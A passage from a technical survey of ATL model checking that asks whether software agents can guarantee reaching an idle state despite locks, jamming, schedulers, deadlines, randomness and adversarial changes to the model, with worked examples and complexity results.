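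For agents with perfect recall, nesting causes the opposite problem. In Jamroga's definitions, a formula is true or false at a state regardless of how the system reached it, so an agent's recall starts afresh at each nested operator. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is then false in S even if agent a saw the lock and remembers it, because the inner part is evaluated in L1 without regard to what the agent saw in T1.

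*Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) avoids this problem by evaluating formulas at histories instead of states. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) puts the memory into the model instead, assuming that the states themselves define what agents remember. In the example, the engineer would add a variable in which agent a records the lock it saw. L1 and L2 would then look different to a, so a memoryless strategy would be enough.

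Adding the variable also makes the engineer decide how much the agent remembers. Perfect recall gives it unlimited memory, so a positive result may depend on an observation that the real program has deleted. Malvone (2023), in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, argues that memoryless strategies are too weak to describe agents' abilities and full-history strategies too strong. One compromise he describes is the *natural strategy*, an ordered list of condition-action rules in which the agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. Perfect recall also limits what can be computed. Dima and Tiplea prove in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) that no algorithm can decide, in every case, whether an ATL property holds when agents have perfect recall but imperfect information.

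An agent can sometimes succeed without learning the hidden fact. In an example from Naumov and Tao, two states look the same to the agent but need opposite instructions, and an earlier instruction can lead from either of two starting points to the same state of that pair. Suppose that a in the two-lock example has a reset command that leads to L1 from both L1 and L2. It can reset and then enter code 1 without learning which lock b took. But it must remember that it has reset. L1 looks the same before and after the reset, so a memoryless agent would either reset forever or never reset.

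### Knowing that it can stop and knowing how

In the first version of the example, where a does not see b take the lock, "always enter code 1" is a uniform strategy that works from L1. An observer who can see the lock knows in L1 that a has a strategy for stopping. Agent a knows this too, because it knows that it is in L1 or L2 and that each of these states has a uniform strategy that works, but it doesn't know which strategy to use.

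Jamroga distinguishes four levels of ability, each of which implies the ones before it. In L1, agent a has the first three.

| Level of ability | In L1 |
|---|---|
| some strategy works, though a may be unable to follow it | true |
| some uniform strategy works from the actual state | true |
| a knows that some uniform strategy works | true |
| a knows of one particular uniform strategy that it works | false |

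He relates the last two levels to Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how. Model checking usually deals with the second and fourth levels, which *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) calls the *objective* and *subjective* semantics. An objective check requires the strategy to succeed from the current state, and a subjective check requires it to succeed from every state the agent considers possible. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) calls them weak and strong uniformity. Both semantics use the same formula, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle, so an engineer has to find out which one a given tool implements.

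Which check a stopping requirement needs depends on who chooses the strategy. If the designers know the starting state and install the strategy in advance, the objective check at that state is enough, because the agent only has to follow the strategy and the designers are the ones who must know that it works. In the two-lock example, this check correctly fails in S because the designers don't know which lock b will take.

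Once the system is running, there may be nobody to choose the agent's strategy for it. Under the objective reading, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is true in both L1 and L2, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is true in S, even though a can only guess the code. A requirement about every reachable state, such as the idle guarantee, therefore needs the subjective reading for its inner part, unless someone else is always available to tell the agent what to do.

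An agent can know how to stop without knowing every step in advance. Jamroga recounts a definition by Robert Moore, an early researcher on knowledge and action in artificial intelligence. Under this definition, an agent can achieve something if it knows an action that will achieve it, or knows an action after which it will be able to achieve it. An agent that can look up which lock b holds and remember the result can stop in this sense, although it does not yet know the code.

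An agent may also stop without knowing it has stopped. If I and D looked the same to a memoryless agent, it could not tell a successful shutdown from a hang, so it could not reliably report which had happened. Naumov and Tao include an axiom that rules this out for agents with perfect recall: if an agent knows how to bring something about in the next step, it can do so in a way that lets it know afterwards that it succeeded.

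### What a coalition knows together

Suppose an operator h can see which lock b took but cannot enter codes. Whether a and h can together stop a depends on what they share and when. The table uses the earlier version, in which a does not see b take the lock.

| What a and h share | ⟨⟨a, h⟩⟩F idle in S | ⟨⟨a, h⟩⟩F idle in L1 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | false | false |
| what they know when they choose their strategy | false | true |
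| everything they observe, at every step | true | true |

The first row is the standard subjective semantics for coalitions. As *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* explains, the strategy has to work from every state at least one member considers possible. In the second row, h tells a about the lock if they are in L1, but in S h has nothing to tell yet. The third row follows *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (2015), where a member's move may depend on anything the group as a whole can distinguish. Jamroga describes coalitions of this kind as single agents in disguise.

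The third row gives the right result only if h has a working communication channel to a throughout the run. Jamroga points out that pooled knowledge is only potential, because the model contains no step in which the members share what they know. If stopping depends on a message from the operator, the engineer should model sending that message as a move by h.

Under the standard semantics, adding a member to a coalition can remove an ability. Suppose that a can now see which lock b took, and that a monitoring service c cannot tell L1 from D. Then ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is true in L1, but ⟨⟨a, c⟩⟩F idle is false there, because c considers D possible and no strategy leads out of D. The service does not interfere with a's plan, but it cannot confirm that the plan will work. This cannot happen under the pooled reading, since Naumov and Tao prove that if a coalition knows how to achieve something, every coalition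 that contains it does too.

The agents who know the plan may also be different from those who carry it out. Jamroga describes a safe that opens only if at least n agents send correct digits of its code at the same moment. Each agent knows whether its own digit matches its neighbours', but only the first and last agents know what their digits are. The first n − 1 agents can work out a plan together, but they are too few to execute it. A shutdown that needs several programs to release their locks together has the same structure, so its designers have to check both that someone can identify the plan and that enough programs can act on it.

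Even if every member knows a plan that works, two members may choose different plans. Jamroga suggests that they agree beforehand on a ranking of their joint strategies and always use the highest-ranked one that is *common knowledge*, meaning everyone knows it works, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Signals between members depend on similar agreements, since a warning light from h is useless to a if a has never learned what it means. In a card game in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025), a player can count on her partner to draw the right conclusion from her move only if she knows that the partner knows her strategy.

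### What the opponents may know

So far the restrictions apply only to agents inside the brackets. The agents outside can still do anything, as if they could see and remember everything. Zhang, Song and Chen (2018), in *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit*, object that this overestimates the outside agents. In their example, several self-driving cars have partial views and limited memory. If some of the cars can achieve a goal against all-seeing opponents, the result is conclusive, but a failure may occur only because the check gave the other cars abilities they don't have.

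This can rule out an acceptable design. Suppose the earlier agent, which has two shutdown channels, now uses a stopping routine that tries channel 1 and channel 2 in turn until a stop signal gets through. As before, b jams one of the channels at each step.

| Channel a is trying | b jams channel 1 | b jams channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| channel 1 | a tries channel 2 next | a is idle |
| channel 2 | a is idle | a tries channel 1 next |

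Under the standard semantics ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is false, because b may jam channels 1 and 2 just as a tries each one. If b cannot see which channel a is trying and remembers nothing, it has to jam the same channel every time, so a gets through by its second attempt. Zhang and colleagues prove that results can change in this way, using a model in which one agent cannot tell three states apart. They propose fixing each agent's information and memory in the model, so that the same limits apply whether the agent is inside or outside the brackets.

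The choice of logic can make the same difference without anyone noticing. ATL with imperfect information, as He and colleagues point out, restricts only the coalition to uniform strategies, while the version of strategy logic with knowledge operators restricts every agent. The stopping routine would fail the check in ATL and pass it in strategy logic when strategies are memoryless. Their own logic lets the engineer choose which agents to bind to a strategy and leave the others unrestricted.

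But b can still block a without observing anything. Since a's strategy is already fixed when b responds, b can follow a list such as "jam 1, jam 2, jam 1, jam 2". With perfect recall this counts as a uniform strategy, because b can always tell how many steps have passed. The same argument applies to any run of any model, so limiting what the opponents see changes the result only if their memory is limited too.

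Even without a strategy, b may jam the right channels by accident, because its moves may depend on user traffic, a clock or random numbers that the model leaves out. Restricting b to memoryless uniform strategies excludes such runs from the check, though they could still occur in the real system. This is a strong reason to keep the standard, cautious semantics as the default for a safety requirement.

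The idle guarantee gives a further reason. In ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle, agent a appears only in the second pair of brackets, so its strategies have to be uniform only there. This mismatch is useful here because the outer part should also cover states that a reaches through a mistake or a lucky guess, although Zhang and colleagues regard this kind of mismatch as an inconsistency.

Knowing b's strategy can also help a. If a knows that b always takes lock 1, then a knows which code to enter. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) makes each agent's strategy part of the system's state, so a formula can describe what a could deduce from its own observations together with b's strategy. The assumption about b then appears in the formula, as Broersen wanted.

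If a design fails the cautious check, an engineer can look at the moves b uses to block the agent. In the stopping routine, b has to alternate between channels. If b is a simple device that can jam only one fixed channel, the engineer can limit b to that move in the model and rerun the check. The new result would not cover a device that switches channels on a timer, even one that cannot see what a is doing.

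## Deadlines, chance, scheduling and attacks that alter the system

The idle guarantee sets no time limit, so an agent that needs ten years to stop can still satisfy it. It also doesn't cover strategies that use chance, and it applies only if the moves in the model never change. Researchers have extended ATL to remove each of these limitations, and some of the extensions take much more computation to check than others.

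### Stopping within a time limit

Nested coalition-logic formulas limit the number of steps an agent takes to stop, but a step may last a microsecond or an hour. *Timed ATL* measures time directly. In *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions*, Jensen, Larsen and colleagues (2025) use models with a finite set of locations and clocks that all advance at the same rate. Each move belongs to one player, may be available only at certain clock values, and may reset some clocks to zero. A location can also limit how long the system stays there. A player's strategy specifies whether to make a particular move or wait at every location and combination of clock values.

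The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F≤k idle means that agent a has a strategy that guarantees the system reaches an idle state within k time units. To evaluate it, we start an extra clock at zero and require the system to become idle before that clock passes k. The idle guarantee with a deadline is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F≤k idle.

Suppose a is waiting to stop because another program, b, holds a lock that a needs. The lock expires after 30 seconds, though b may release it sooner, and a can then stop. Here ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F≤30 idle is true, but ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F≤10 idle is false because b may keep the lock for the full 30 seconds. If b can renew the lock once before it expires, a can guarantee only that it will stop within 60 seconds. If b can renew it without limit, a cannot guarantee that it will ever stop.

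Timed models can also contain runs that could not happen in reality. Jensen and colleagues allow a player to make infinitely many moves in no time. If b can send a status request that takes no time, it can keep sending requests forever, and the clock never reaches 30. The check then fails, although no real program could do this. An agent can also pass a check wrongly in the same way, for instance by making an endless series of instant moves so that a crash due in five seconds never happens. An engineer can prevent both errors by requiring a minimum delay between moves.

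Because clocks take real values, a timed model has infinitely many states. The algorithm of Jensen and colleagues therefore groups clock values into *zones*, sets described by conditions such as x ≤ 30. It starts with the question of whether the whole formula holds at the starting location. It then creates smaller questions, only as needed, about parts of the formula and about the locations that can come next. Whenever it answers one, it updates the questions that depend on it. It can stop once it has answered the original question, often without exploring the whole model.

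Jensen and colleagues tested two ways of reducing the number of questions on 236 combinations of model and formula. The first merges a question about a small zone into the same question about a larger zone that contains it. This was more than ten times faster than the basic algorithm. The second immediately expands every zone to all the clock values that the location allows, which leaves one question for each pair of a location and a subformula. It was almost ten times faster than the first on the hardest problems, but slower on easy ones.

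An earlier tool, Uppaal Tiga, could handle only 150 of the 236 combinations because it does not accept nested coalitions. The idle guarantee with a deadline has this nesting, so it needs the newer algorithm. Jensen and colleagues do not prove a worst-case bound for that algorithm, so the evidence of its speed consists of these running times.

### Choosing a channel at random

In the earlier state with two shutdown channels, b can defeat any fixed rule by jamming the channel that a is about to use. A *randomised strategy* instead gives each move a probability. Suppose a picks a channel by tossing a fair coin each round, and b must choose which channel to jam without seeing the result. Then a gets through with probability 1/2 in each round, whatever b does. The chance that a is still not idle after n rounds is 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about 1 in a million after twenty.

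The chance that b has guessed correctly in every round shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue, so a reaches an idle state with probability 1. But the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is false, because ATL's operator covers every possible run, including the one in which b guesses correctly for ever, which has probability 0.

A biased coin would work less well. If a picks channel 1 with probability 0.9, b can jam channel 1 every time, and a still has a 35% chance of not being idle after ten rounds. Even a fair coin doesn't help if b sees the result before jamming, or can predict the output of a's random number generator.

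*Probabilistic ATL* adds a probability threshold to the strategic operator. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩P≥p F idle means that agent a has a strategy, possibly randomised, that reaches an idle state with probability at least p whatever the other agents do. When p is 1, the strategy reaches an idle state *almost surely*.

A program can calculate such probabilities by working backwards from the deadline. Let vₙ be the highest probability of being idle within n rounds that agent a can guarantee, so v₀ = 0. If agent a picks the free channel, it is idle. If it picks the jammed one, it has n − 1 rounds left and can still guarantee becoming idle with probability vₙ₋₁. A fair coin makes the two cases equally likely, so vₙ = ½ + ½vₙ₋₁, which gives ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on. Agent a can therefore guarantee a probability of at least 0.999 of being idle within ten rounds, but not within nine.

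The difficulty of checking formulas with probabilities depends heavily on how much agents remember. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, 2023) points out that adding probabilities to strategy logic makes model checking undecidable unless strategies are memoryless, such as tossing the same coin in every round.

### When "almost surely" is enough

Stopping almost surely is an acceptable standard if failed attempts do no harm, every new attempt has at least some fixed chance of success, and it doesn't matter when the agent stops. The two-channel agent meets the first two conditions. The agent that must guess between two release codes fails the first, since a random guess gives it a 50% chance of stopping and it gets no second attempt.

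The second condition can fail if b learns from each round. Suppose a's chance of success is 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. These chances are all positive, but they shrink so quickly that the probability of never stopping is 1/2.

Attempts may also fail for a shared reason. If a network loses each stop signal independently with probability 0.1, three signals all fail with probability 0.001. But a cut cable would block all three, so a calculation that assumes independent losses would greatly underestimate the risk that every signal fails.

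Sometimes an agent can make a safe stop as likely as it wants, short of certain. Suppose b can send a single disruptive request. The request makes a hang for good if a tries to stop in that same step, but does no harm if a is still working, in which case a can stop safely afterwards. If a tries to stop with probability 1% at each step, the request makes it hang with probability at most 1%. If b never sends the request, a stops after 100 steps on average.

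So ⟨⟨a⟩⟩P≥0.99 F idle is true, and a can guarantee a higher probability by waiting longer on average. But ⟨⟨a⟩⟩P≥1 F idle is false. If a might try to stop at some step while b still has its request, b can send the request at that step. Otherwise, b can keep its request forever and a never stops.

When it matters how soon an agent stops, the requirement should include both a probability and a deadline. If an operator runs a million separate shutdowns of the two-channel agent and allows ten rounds for each, about 977 will miss the deadline, even though each would finish with probability 1 given unlimited time.

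### Schedulers that never give the agent a turn

Programs that share a processor take turns, and a scheduler decides which one runs next. Alur and colleagues model the scheduler as a player that picks one of the other players at each step, and the chosen player alone determines the next state. Suppose agent a has a stop move that always works. The scheduler can pick b at every step, so a may never get to use that move, and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is false even though b does nothing to interfere.

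A *fairness constraint* excludes runs like this one. It specifies certain moves of one player in certain states. Alur and colleagues define two versions:

- Under *weak fairness*, if the moves are available at every step from some point on, the player must make one of them infinitely often.
- Under *strong fairness*, if the moves are available infinitely often, even with interruptions, the player must make one of them infinitely often.

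Strong fairness implies weak fairness, and the two are equivalent for the scheduler because it can pick agent a at every step. Either one gives agent a infinitely many turns, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle becomes true.

The versions give different results for the railway crossing described earlier. Without a fairness constraint, the train cannot guarantee that it will enter the gate. Now suppose a fairness constraint applies to the controller's move of granting a request, which is available only while a request is pending. The train makes a new request each time the controller rejects one.

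| What the controller does | Weakly fair | Strongly fair |
|---|---|---|
| delays one request for ever | no | no |
| denies every request | yes | no |
| denies two requests, grants the third, and repeats | yes | yes |

Each denial returns the train to a state with no pending request, where the controller has nothing to grant. Granting is therefore never continuously available, so weak fairness allows the controller to deny every request. Strong fairness rules this out because granting becomes available again every time the train asks. The train can thus guarantee entering the gate under strong but not weak fairness. The same is true of an agent that must ask a lock manager for permission to shut down, if the manager can keep replying "busy, ask again".

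In the three-state example, weak fairness is enough. Because b's release move is available at every step in L, requiring it to be weakly fair prevents b from holding the lock for ever. Agent a can then guarantee reaching an idle state from W by stopping, so the idle guarantee holds in every state, with no constraint on c.

Fairness does not limit how long the agent waits. Even a strongly fair controller may deny a million requests before it grants one, so the train cannot guarantee entering by any particular deadline. Testing cannot show that a controller is unfair either, because every finite run can continue in a fair way, as Alur and colleagues note. If a real scheduler has a maximum waiting time, an engineer can put that limit in a timed model and check whether the agent can meet a deadline.

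To check that a scheduler is fair, the algorithm adds a counter to the model. The counter starts at 1 and moves to the next number when the scheduler picks the player with the current number. After the last player it returns to 1. The scheduler is fair exactly when the counter returns to 1 infinitely often, so the algorithm only has to track this event.

Alur and colleagues prove that checking under weak fairness takes polynomial time, at most proportional to m² × w³ × ℓ for a model with m combinations of moves, w fairness constraints and a formula of length ℓ. Strong fairness makes the problem PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. The time bound for strong fairness is m^O(w) × ℓ, which grows exponentially with the number of constraints but is polynomial if that number is fixed. Engineers therefore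 have good reason to use weak fairness wherever it is realistic and sufficient.

### Attackers that block moves for a time

An attacker may also change which moves are possible, for example by disabling a shutdown service. *Obstruction Alternating-time Temporal Logic* (Catta, Leneutre and colleagues, 2024) adds a player called the *demon*, which belongs to no coalition. At each step, the demon can disable some of the combinations of moves available in the current state, but must leave at least one. Each combination has a cost, and the total cost of those disabled in one step can be at most n. The disabled combinations become available again after that step.

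The logic's operator ⟦A⟧ⁿ means that a demon with budget n has a strategy that, whatever coalition A does, leaves at least one run with the stated property. This differs from ⟦A⟧ without a number, which meant "coalition A cannot prevent". The formula ⟦a⟧ⁿG ¬idle is true if the demon can stop a from guaranteeing an idle state, so we write the requirement as its negation:

¬⟦a⟧ⁿG ¬idle

This means that against every strategy of the demon, agent a has a strategy that guarantees reaching an idle state. The order matters here too, because a can choose its strategy after the demon does, and so learns which moves are disabled before it acts.

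A longer formula, ¬⟦∅⟧⁰F⟦a⟧ⁿG ¬idle, covers every reachable state and corresponds to the idle guarantee. Its outer part has a budget of 0, so the system runs without obstruction. Its inner part is true if the demon could block a from the state the system has reached.

Suppose a is the only agent with a choice of moves. It can continue working or use either of two shutdown moves, which cost 2 and 3 to disable. A demon with a budget of 4 can disable only one shutdown move at a time, so a can stop. With a budget of 5, the demon can disable both at every step and keep a working forever. The smallest budget that makes the requirement false measures the resources an attacker would need.

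Catta and colleagues themselves use the demon as a defender. In their example, two attackers, Alice and Bob, can launch an attack once they control two servers and a third user, David, has obtained a certain resource. The defender needs a budget of 3 to ensure that, whatever Alice and Bob do, there is at least one run on which they never become able to attack. This protection is weak because the attack may still succeed on other runs. The idle requirement doesn't have this weakness because negating the formula turns "at least one run" into "no run".

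Catta and colleagues show that checking obstruction ATL takes polynomial time.

### Attackers that change the system permanently

An attacker may permanently delete a shutdown service. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) introduces three logics for permanent changes to a model. A demon removes transitions in strategic deconstruction logic, an angel adds them in strategic construction logic, and strategic update logic includes both. A single *traveller* moves through the model, and before each move the demon or angel can change the model, with a new budget every time. The demon must leave every state with at least one outgoing transition.

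If agent a is the traveller, the formula [demonⁿ]F idle expresses the requirement that a can stop from the current state. It holds when, for every strategy of a demon with budget n, the traveller has some way of moving that reaches an idle state.

An agent's ability to stop can depend on whether an attacker's changes are permanent. Suppose agent a is in state S, finishing a job, and its only move leads to state W. From W, it can return to S or take either of two routes to an idle state. Blocking or removing any transition costs 1, and the attacker has a budget of 1 per step.

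| | While a is in S | Once a is in W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| temporary blocking | the demon cannot affect W yet | it blocks one route | a takes the other route and stops |
| permanent removal | the demon removes one route from W | it removes the other route | a can never stop |

A demon that makes permanent changes can prepare before a stop request arrives. Its budget doesn't limit how many transitions it removes in total, so a demon whose budget covers any single removal may eventually remove every route to an idle state. Under the formula [demonⁿ]F idle, the agent can head for an idle state as soon as the demon starts removing transitions. A positive result therefore doesn't cover an agent that keeps working during an attack and tries to stop only later.

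An angel can represent a repair service. In one example by Catta and colleagues, a user who enters a wrong password gets stuck in an error state. The angel can restore a way out at a cost of 1 but cannot make the user take it. A repair service can likewise restore an agent's route to an idle state without ensuring that the agent stops.

Model checking is PSPACE-complete for the logics with only a demon or only an angel. For the full logic with both, Catta and colleagues prove that exponential memory is enough. Permanent changes are harder to analyse partly because the state must also record which transitions remain. A model with 40 removable transitions can have up to 2⁴⁰ versions, or about a trillion.

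### Small breaches of an assumption

Many stopping requirements depend on an assumption about other programs. Let "quiet" mean that b and c are not both sending requests, and let "prompt" mean that no stop command is overdue. A designer might require ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(G quiet → G prompt), an ATL\* formula which says that agent a has a single strategy that ensures no stop command is ever overdue if b and c are always quiet. If b and c both send requests even once, "G quiet" is false and the implication is true. Agent a could then ignore every later stop command and still satisfy the formula. It could even provoke the double request itself to satisfy the formula.

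*Robust ATL* is meant to ensure that a small breach of an assumption causes at most a small breach of the goal. Murano and colleagues replace true and false with five truth values, based on how close a property comes to holding at every point of a run. An implication is fully true if the goal's value is at least as high as the assumption's, so the agent has to meet the goal only as fully as the assumption holds.

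| When the others are quiet | Value | When a must be prompt |
|---|---|---|
| always | 1111 | always |
| always from some point on | 0111 | at least always from some point on |
| infinitely often | 0011 | at least infinitely often |
| at least once | 0001 | at least once |
| never | 0000 | no requirement |

If b and c send double requests only a finite number of times, a may miss only a finite number of stop commands and, after some point, must always be prompt.

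This scale can also grade the idle guarantee. In the three-state example, the guarantee has the value 0000 in W, because a may keep working forever without gaining the ability to force an idle state. In I it has the value 0001, because a has that ability at the start but may resume work and never regain it.

In this logic, "small" describes how breaches are spread over time, not how many there are or how much harm they do. A million overdue commands followed by perfect behaviour rank as better than one overdue command every year forever. A designer who cares about an agent's first month of operation would probably reverse that ranking.

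Using five values leaves the problem in the same complexity class. Murano and colleagues prove that checking robust ATL is complete for polynomial time, as is checking ATL. Formulas such as the implication above need robust ATL\*, and checking them takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as it does for ordinary ATL\*.

A designer can limit how often breaches occur by setting a bound on a long-run average. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) extends ATL\* with such bounds. If every step with an overdue command counts as −1 and every other step as 0, an average of at least −0.001 allows at most one such step in a thousand in the long run. The same strategy has to achieve both this average and the temporal goal, and Najib shows that checking the two separately is not enough. With a bound on one average, this checking problem is in the same complexity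 class as for ATL\*. A long-run average ignores any finite series of failures, however long, so limiting early failures requires a separate condition with a deadline.

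## How the check is computed and what it costs

If agent a has two moves in each of 50 states, it has 2⁵⁰ memoryless strategies, or about a quadrillion. Testing them one at a time would be impractical, so the usual algorithm for ATL works backwards from the idle states instead.

### Working backwards

Alur and colleagues give an algorithm that finds every state where ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle is true:

1. Put all the idle states in a set.
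2. Add every state in which a has a move that leads into the set whatever the other agents do.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The final set is a *fixed point*, meaning another round would not change it. The algorithm always finishes because the model has finitely many states.

In the three-state example, the set starts as {I}. Agent a has no move in W or L that is certain to lead to I, so the set stays {I}.

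Suppose the designers repair the system by adding an "abort" move for a in L that always leads to I. State L now has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of moves instead of 4, which brings the model's total to 18. The first round expands the set from {I} to {L, I}, because a can abort in L. The second round expands it to {W, L, I}, because a stop command in W leads to either I or L, and both are already in the set.

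The repair does not prevent double requests, and a stop command in W can still put the agent in L. State W joins the set because a can now leave L.

To check the idle guarantee, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle, the algorithm starts with the set of states that satisfy the inner formula, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle. It repeatedly removes every state from which some combination of moves leads outside the set, until no such state remains. In the original model, it starts with {I} and removes I, because a may resume work and enter W. This leaves the set empty, so the guarantee is false in every state. In the repaired model, it starts with all three states and removes none, so the guarantee holds.

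The engineer still has to establish that the real abort command works no matter how b and c behave, and that the agent is safe after giving up while waiting for a lock.

### Getting a stopping strategy from the run

*Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) points out that most ATL algorithms try to build a winning strategy while checking whether one exists. Here the program only has to record, for each state it adds to the set, which move qualified that state.

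| State | Joins the set | Recorded move | Steps to idleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | at the start | none needed | 0 |
| L | in round 1 | abort | 1 |
| W | in round 2 | stop | at most 2 |

The result is a lookup table that a controller without memory can follow. By following it from a state that joins in round n, agent a reaches an idle state in at most n steps.

The program has to record each state's move when the state joins the set. Once the set contains all three states, every move leads into it, including "wait" in L and "continue" in W, so an agent that chose its moves only to stay inside the set might never stop.

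A failed check is also useful. If a state never joins the set, then for each move a can make there, the other agents have a response that leads to another state outside the set. They can keep doing this forever, whatever strategy a uses and however much a remembers. In the original model, b and c respond by both sending requests in W and both holding the lock in L, so the engineer can see where the fault is.

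These responses may depend on a's move, as they do for the agent with two shutdown channels, so they do not prove that any agent or coalition can block a. To find out which coalitions can, the engineer runs the second kind of search on a formula such as ⟨⟨b, c⟩⟩G ¬idle. The search starts with {W, L} and removes states from which b and c cannot keep the system inside the set. In the original model it removes neither state, so b and c form a blocking coalition. For b alone it removes both, because c may stay quiet in W and release the lock in L. With 19 other agents there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 coalitions to consider, though the engineer can skip any that contains a coalition already known to block.

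### Why the search takes linear time

To save time, Alur and colleagues avoid rescanning the whole model in every round by splitting each step of the system in two. First agent a picks a move, and then the other agents respond. Agent a needs only one move for which every response leads into the set. This structure is an *AND–OR graph*, which computer scientists already knew how to search quickly.

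One such method counts, for each of a's moves, the responses that do not yet lead into the set. Whenever the program adds a state to the set, it subtracts the responses that lead to that state from the counts. When a move's count reaches zero, the program also adds the state where that move is available. The counts for W and L in the repaired model change as follows.

| Move of a | At the start | After I joins | After L joins |
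|---|---|---|---|
| abort in L | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| wait in L | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| stop in W | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| continue in W | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The program subtracts each combination of moves at most once, so its running time is proportional to the number of combinations. Without the abort move, the counts for "wait in L" and "stop in W" would both stay at 1, because the program would never subtract the double hold or the double request.

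The algorithm runs one search for each strategic operator. Checking a formula of length ℓ on a model with m combinations therefore takes time proportional to m × ℓ. The idle guarantee has two strategic operators, so it needs two searches.

Checking cooperative possibility, AG EF idle, also takes time proportional to m × ℓ, but it needs only an ordinary graph search for paths. For a fixed formula, the memory this search needs grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. Alur and colleagues prove that checking ATL is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, even for a fixed formula, so researchers do not expect to find a method for ATL that uses so little memory.

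### What more expressive formulas cost

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the time or memory they need in the worst case. They call a problem *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. The following classes matter here:

- PTIME contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An example is Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true.
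- Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it could consult an instant solver for NP problems.
- 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which already exceeds four billion when n is 5.

A *non-elementary* problem eventually outgrows any fixed number of stacked exponentials.

The table gives the computational complexity for *explicit* models, which list every state and every combination of moves. Jamroga and Dix (2006) proved one of the results in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed Δ₂ᴾ-complete*. The other proofs are in papers already discussed.

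| What the program checks | Cost | Reason | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | PTIME-complete, time proportional to m × ℓ | one backward search per operator | Alur and colleagues |
| ATL\* | 2EXPTIME-complete | the automaton for a temporal goal can be doubly exponential in size | Alur and colleagues |
| Strategy logic | non-elementary | removing strategy quantifiers can cause one exponential increase after another | Mogavero and colleagues |
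| Strategy logic with one goal at a time | 2EXPTIME-complete | the program can choose moves separately for each history | Mogavero and colleagues |
| ATL with uniform memoryless strategies | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | the program has to find a whole strategy at once | Jamroga and Dix |
| ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall | undecidable | two agents with different views can simulate any computer | Dima and Tiplea |

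For ATL\*, Alur and colleagues build one automaton that accepts trees in which every run meets the goal, and another that accepts the trees the coalition's strategies can produce. The coalition has a suitable strategy if there is a tree that both automata accept. The matching lower bound comes from a problem already known to be this hard, which is deciding whether some program can satisfy a given LTL formula for all possible inputs.

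This complexity comes mostly from the length of the formula. For formulas of bounded length, checking ATL\* takes time polynomial in the size of the model, although the exponent may be large. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents what it describes as the first implementation for full ATL\* on infinite runs. The implementation combines the model with an automaton for the goal and turns the result into a *parity game*. Each position has a number, and the coalition wins if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even.

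Some ATL\* requirements have a cheaper equivalent in ATL. An earlier example required one strategy that finishes a task and always keeps the agent able to stop. If p stands for ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle, that requirement is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F done ∧ G p). ATL has another temporal operator, U, where p U q means that q becomes true at some point and p is true at every point before then. The requirement is equivalent to

⟨⟨a⟩⟩(p U (done ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G p)).

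Agent a keeps its ability to stop until it finishes the task in a state where it has a strategy for keeping that ability. It then switches to that strategy. The algorithm handles U like F, except that step 2 adds only states where p is true, so an engineer can check this requirement in linear time on an explicit model.

Mogavero and colleagues prove that checking a strategy logic formula also takes time polynomial in the size of the model. The time rises steeply with the length of the formula, depending on how many times it alternates between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". They avoid these repeated increases in the one-goal fragment, where a move needs to depend only on what the other strategies prescribe along the current history. The formula ∃x∀y∀z (a, x)(b, y)(c, z) F idle has only one goal, so it belongs to this fragment. Malvone also lists a simple-goal fragment of strategy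 logic that is no harder to check than ATL. With these fragments, an engineer can name strategies in a stopping requirement and avoid the longer checking time of the full logic.

### When the agent sees only part of the state

The backward search no longer works if agents have to use uniform strategies. In the earlier example with two locks, the search adds L1 because code 1 works there, then L2 because code 2 works there, and finally S. But agent a cannot tell L1 from L2, so it cannot use a different code in each.

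Modifying the search to add states that look alike only when a single move leads from all of them into the set would reject some strategies that work. Suppose two states look the same to agent a, which has a stop button in both. Pressing the button in the first state leads to an idle state I, while pressing it in the second leads to the first. Always pressing the button therefore reaches I within two steps from either state, but no move leads from both states into {I} in one step, so the modified search adds neither. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023) reports more generally that the fixed-point approach does not carry over to imperfect information.

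The standard method, which *I Would If I Could* (2026) summarises, has to consider a strategy as a whole:

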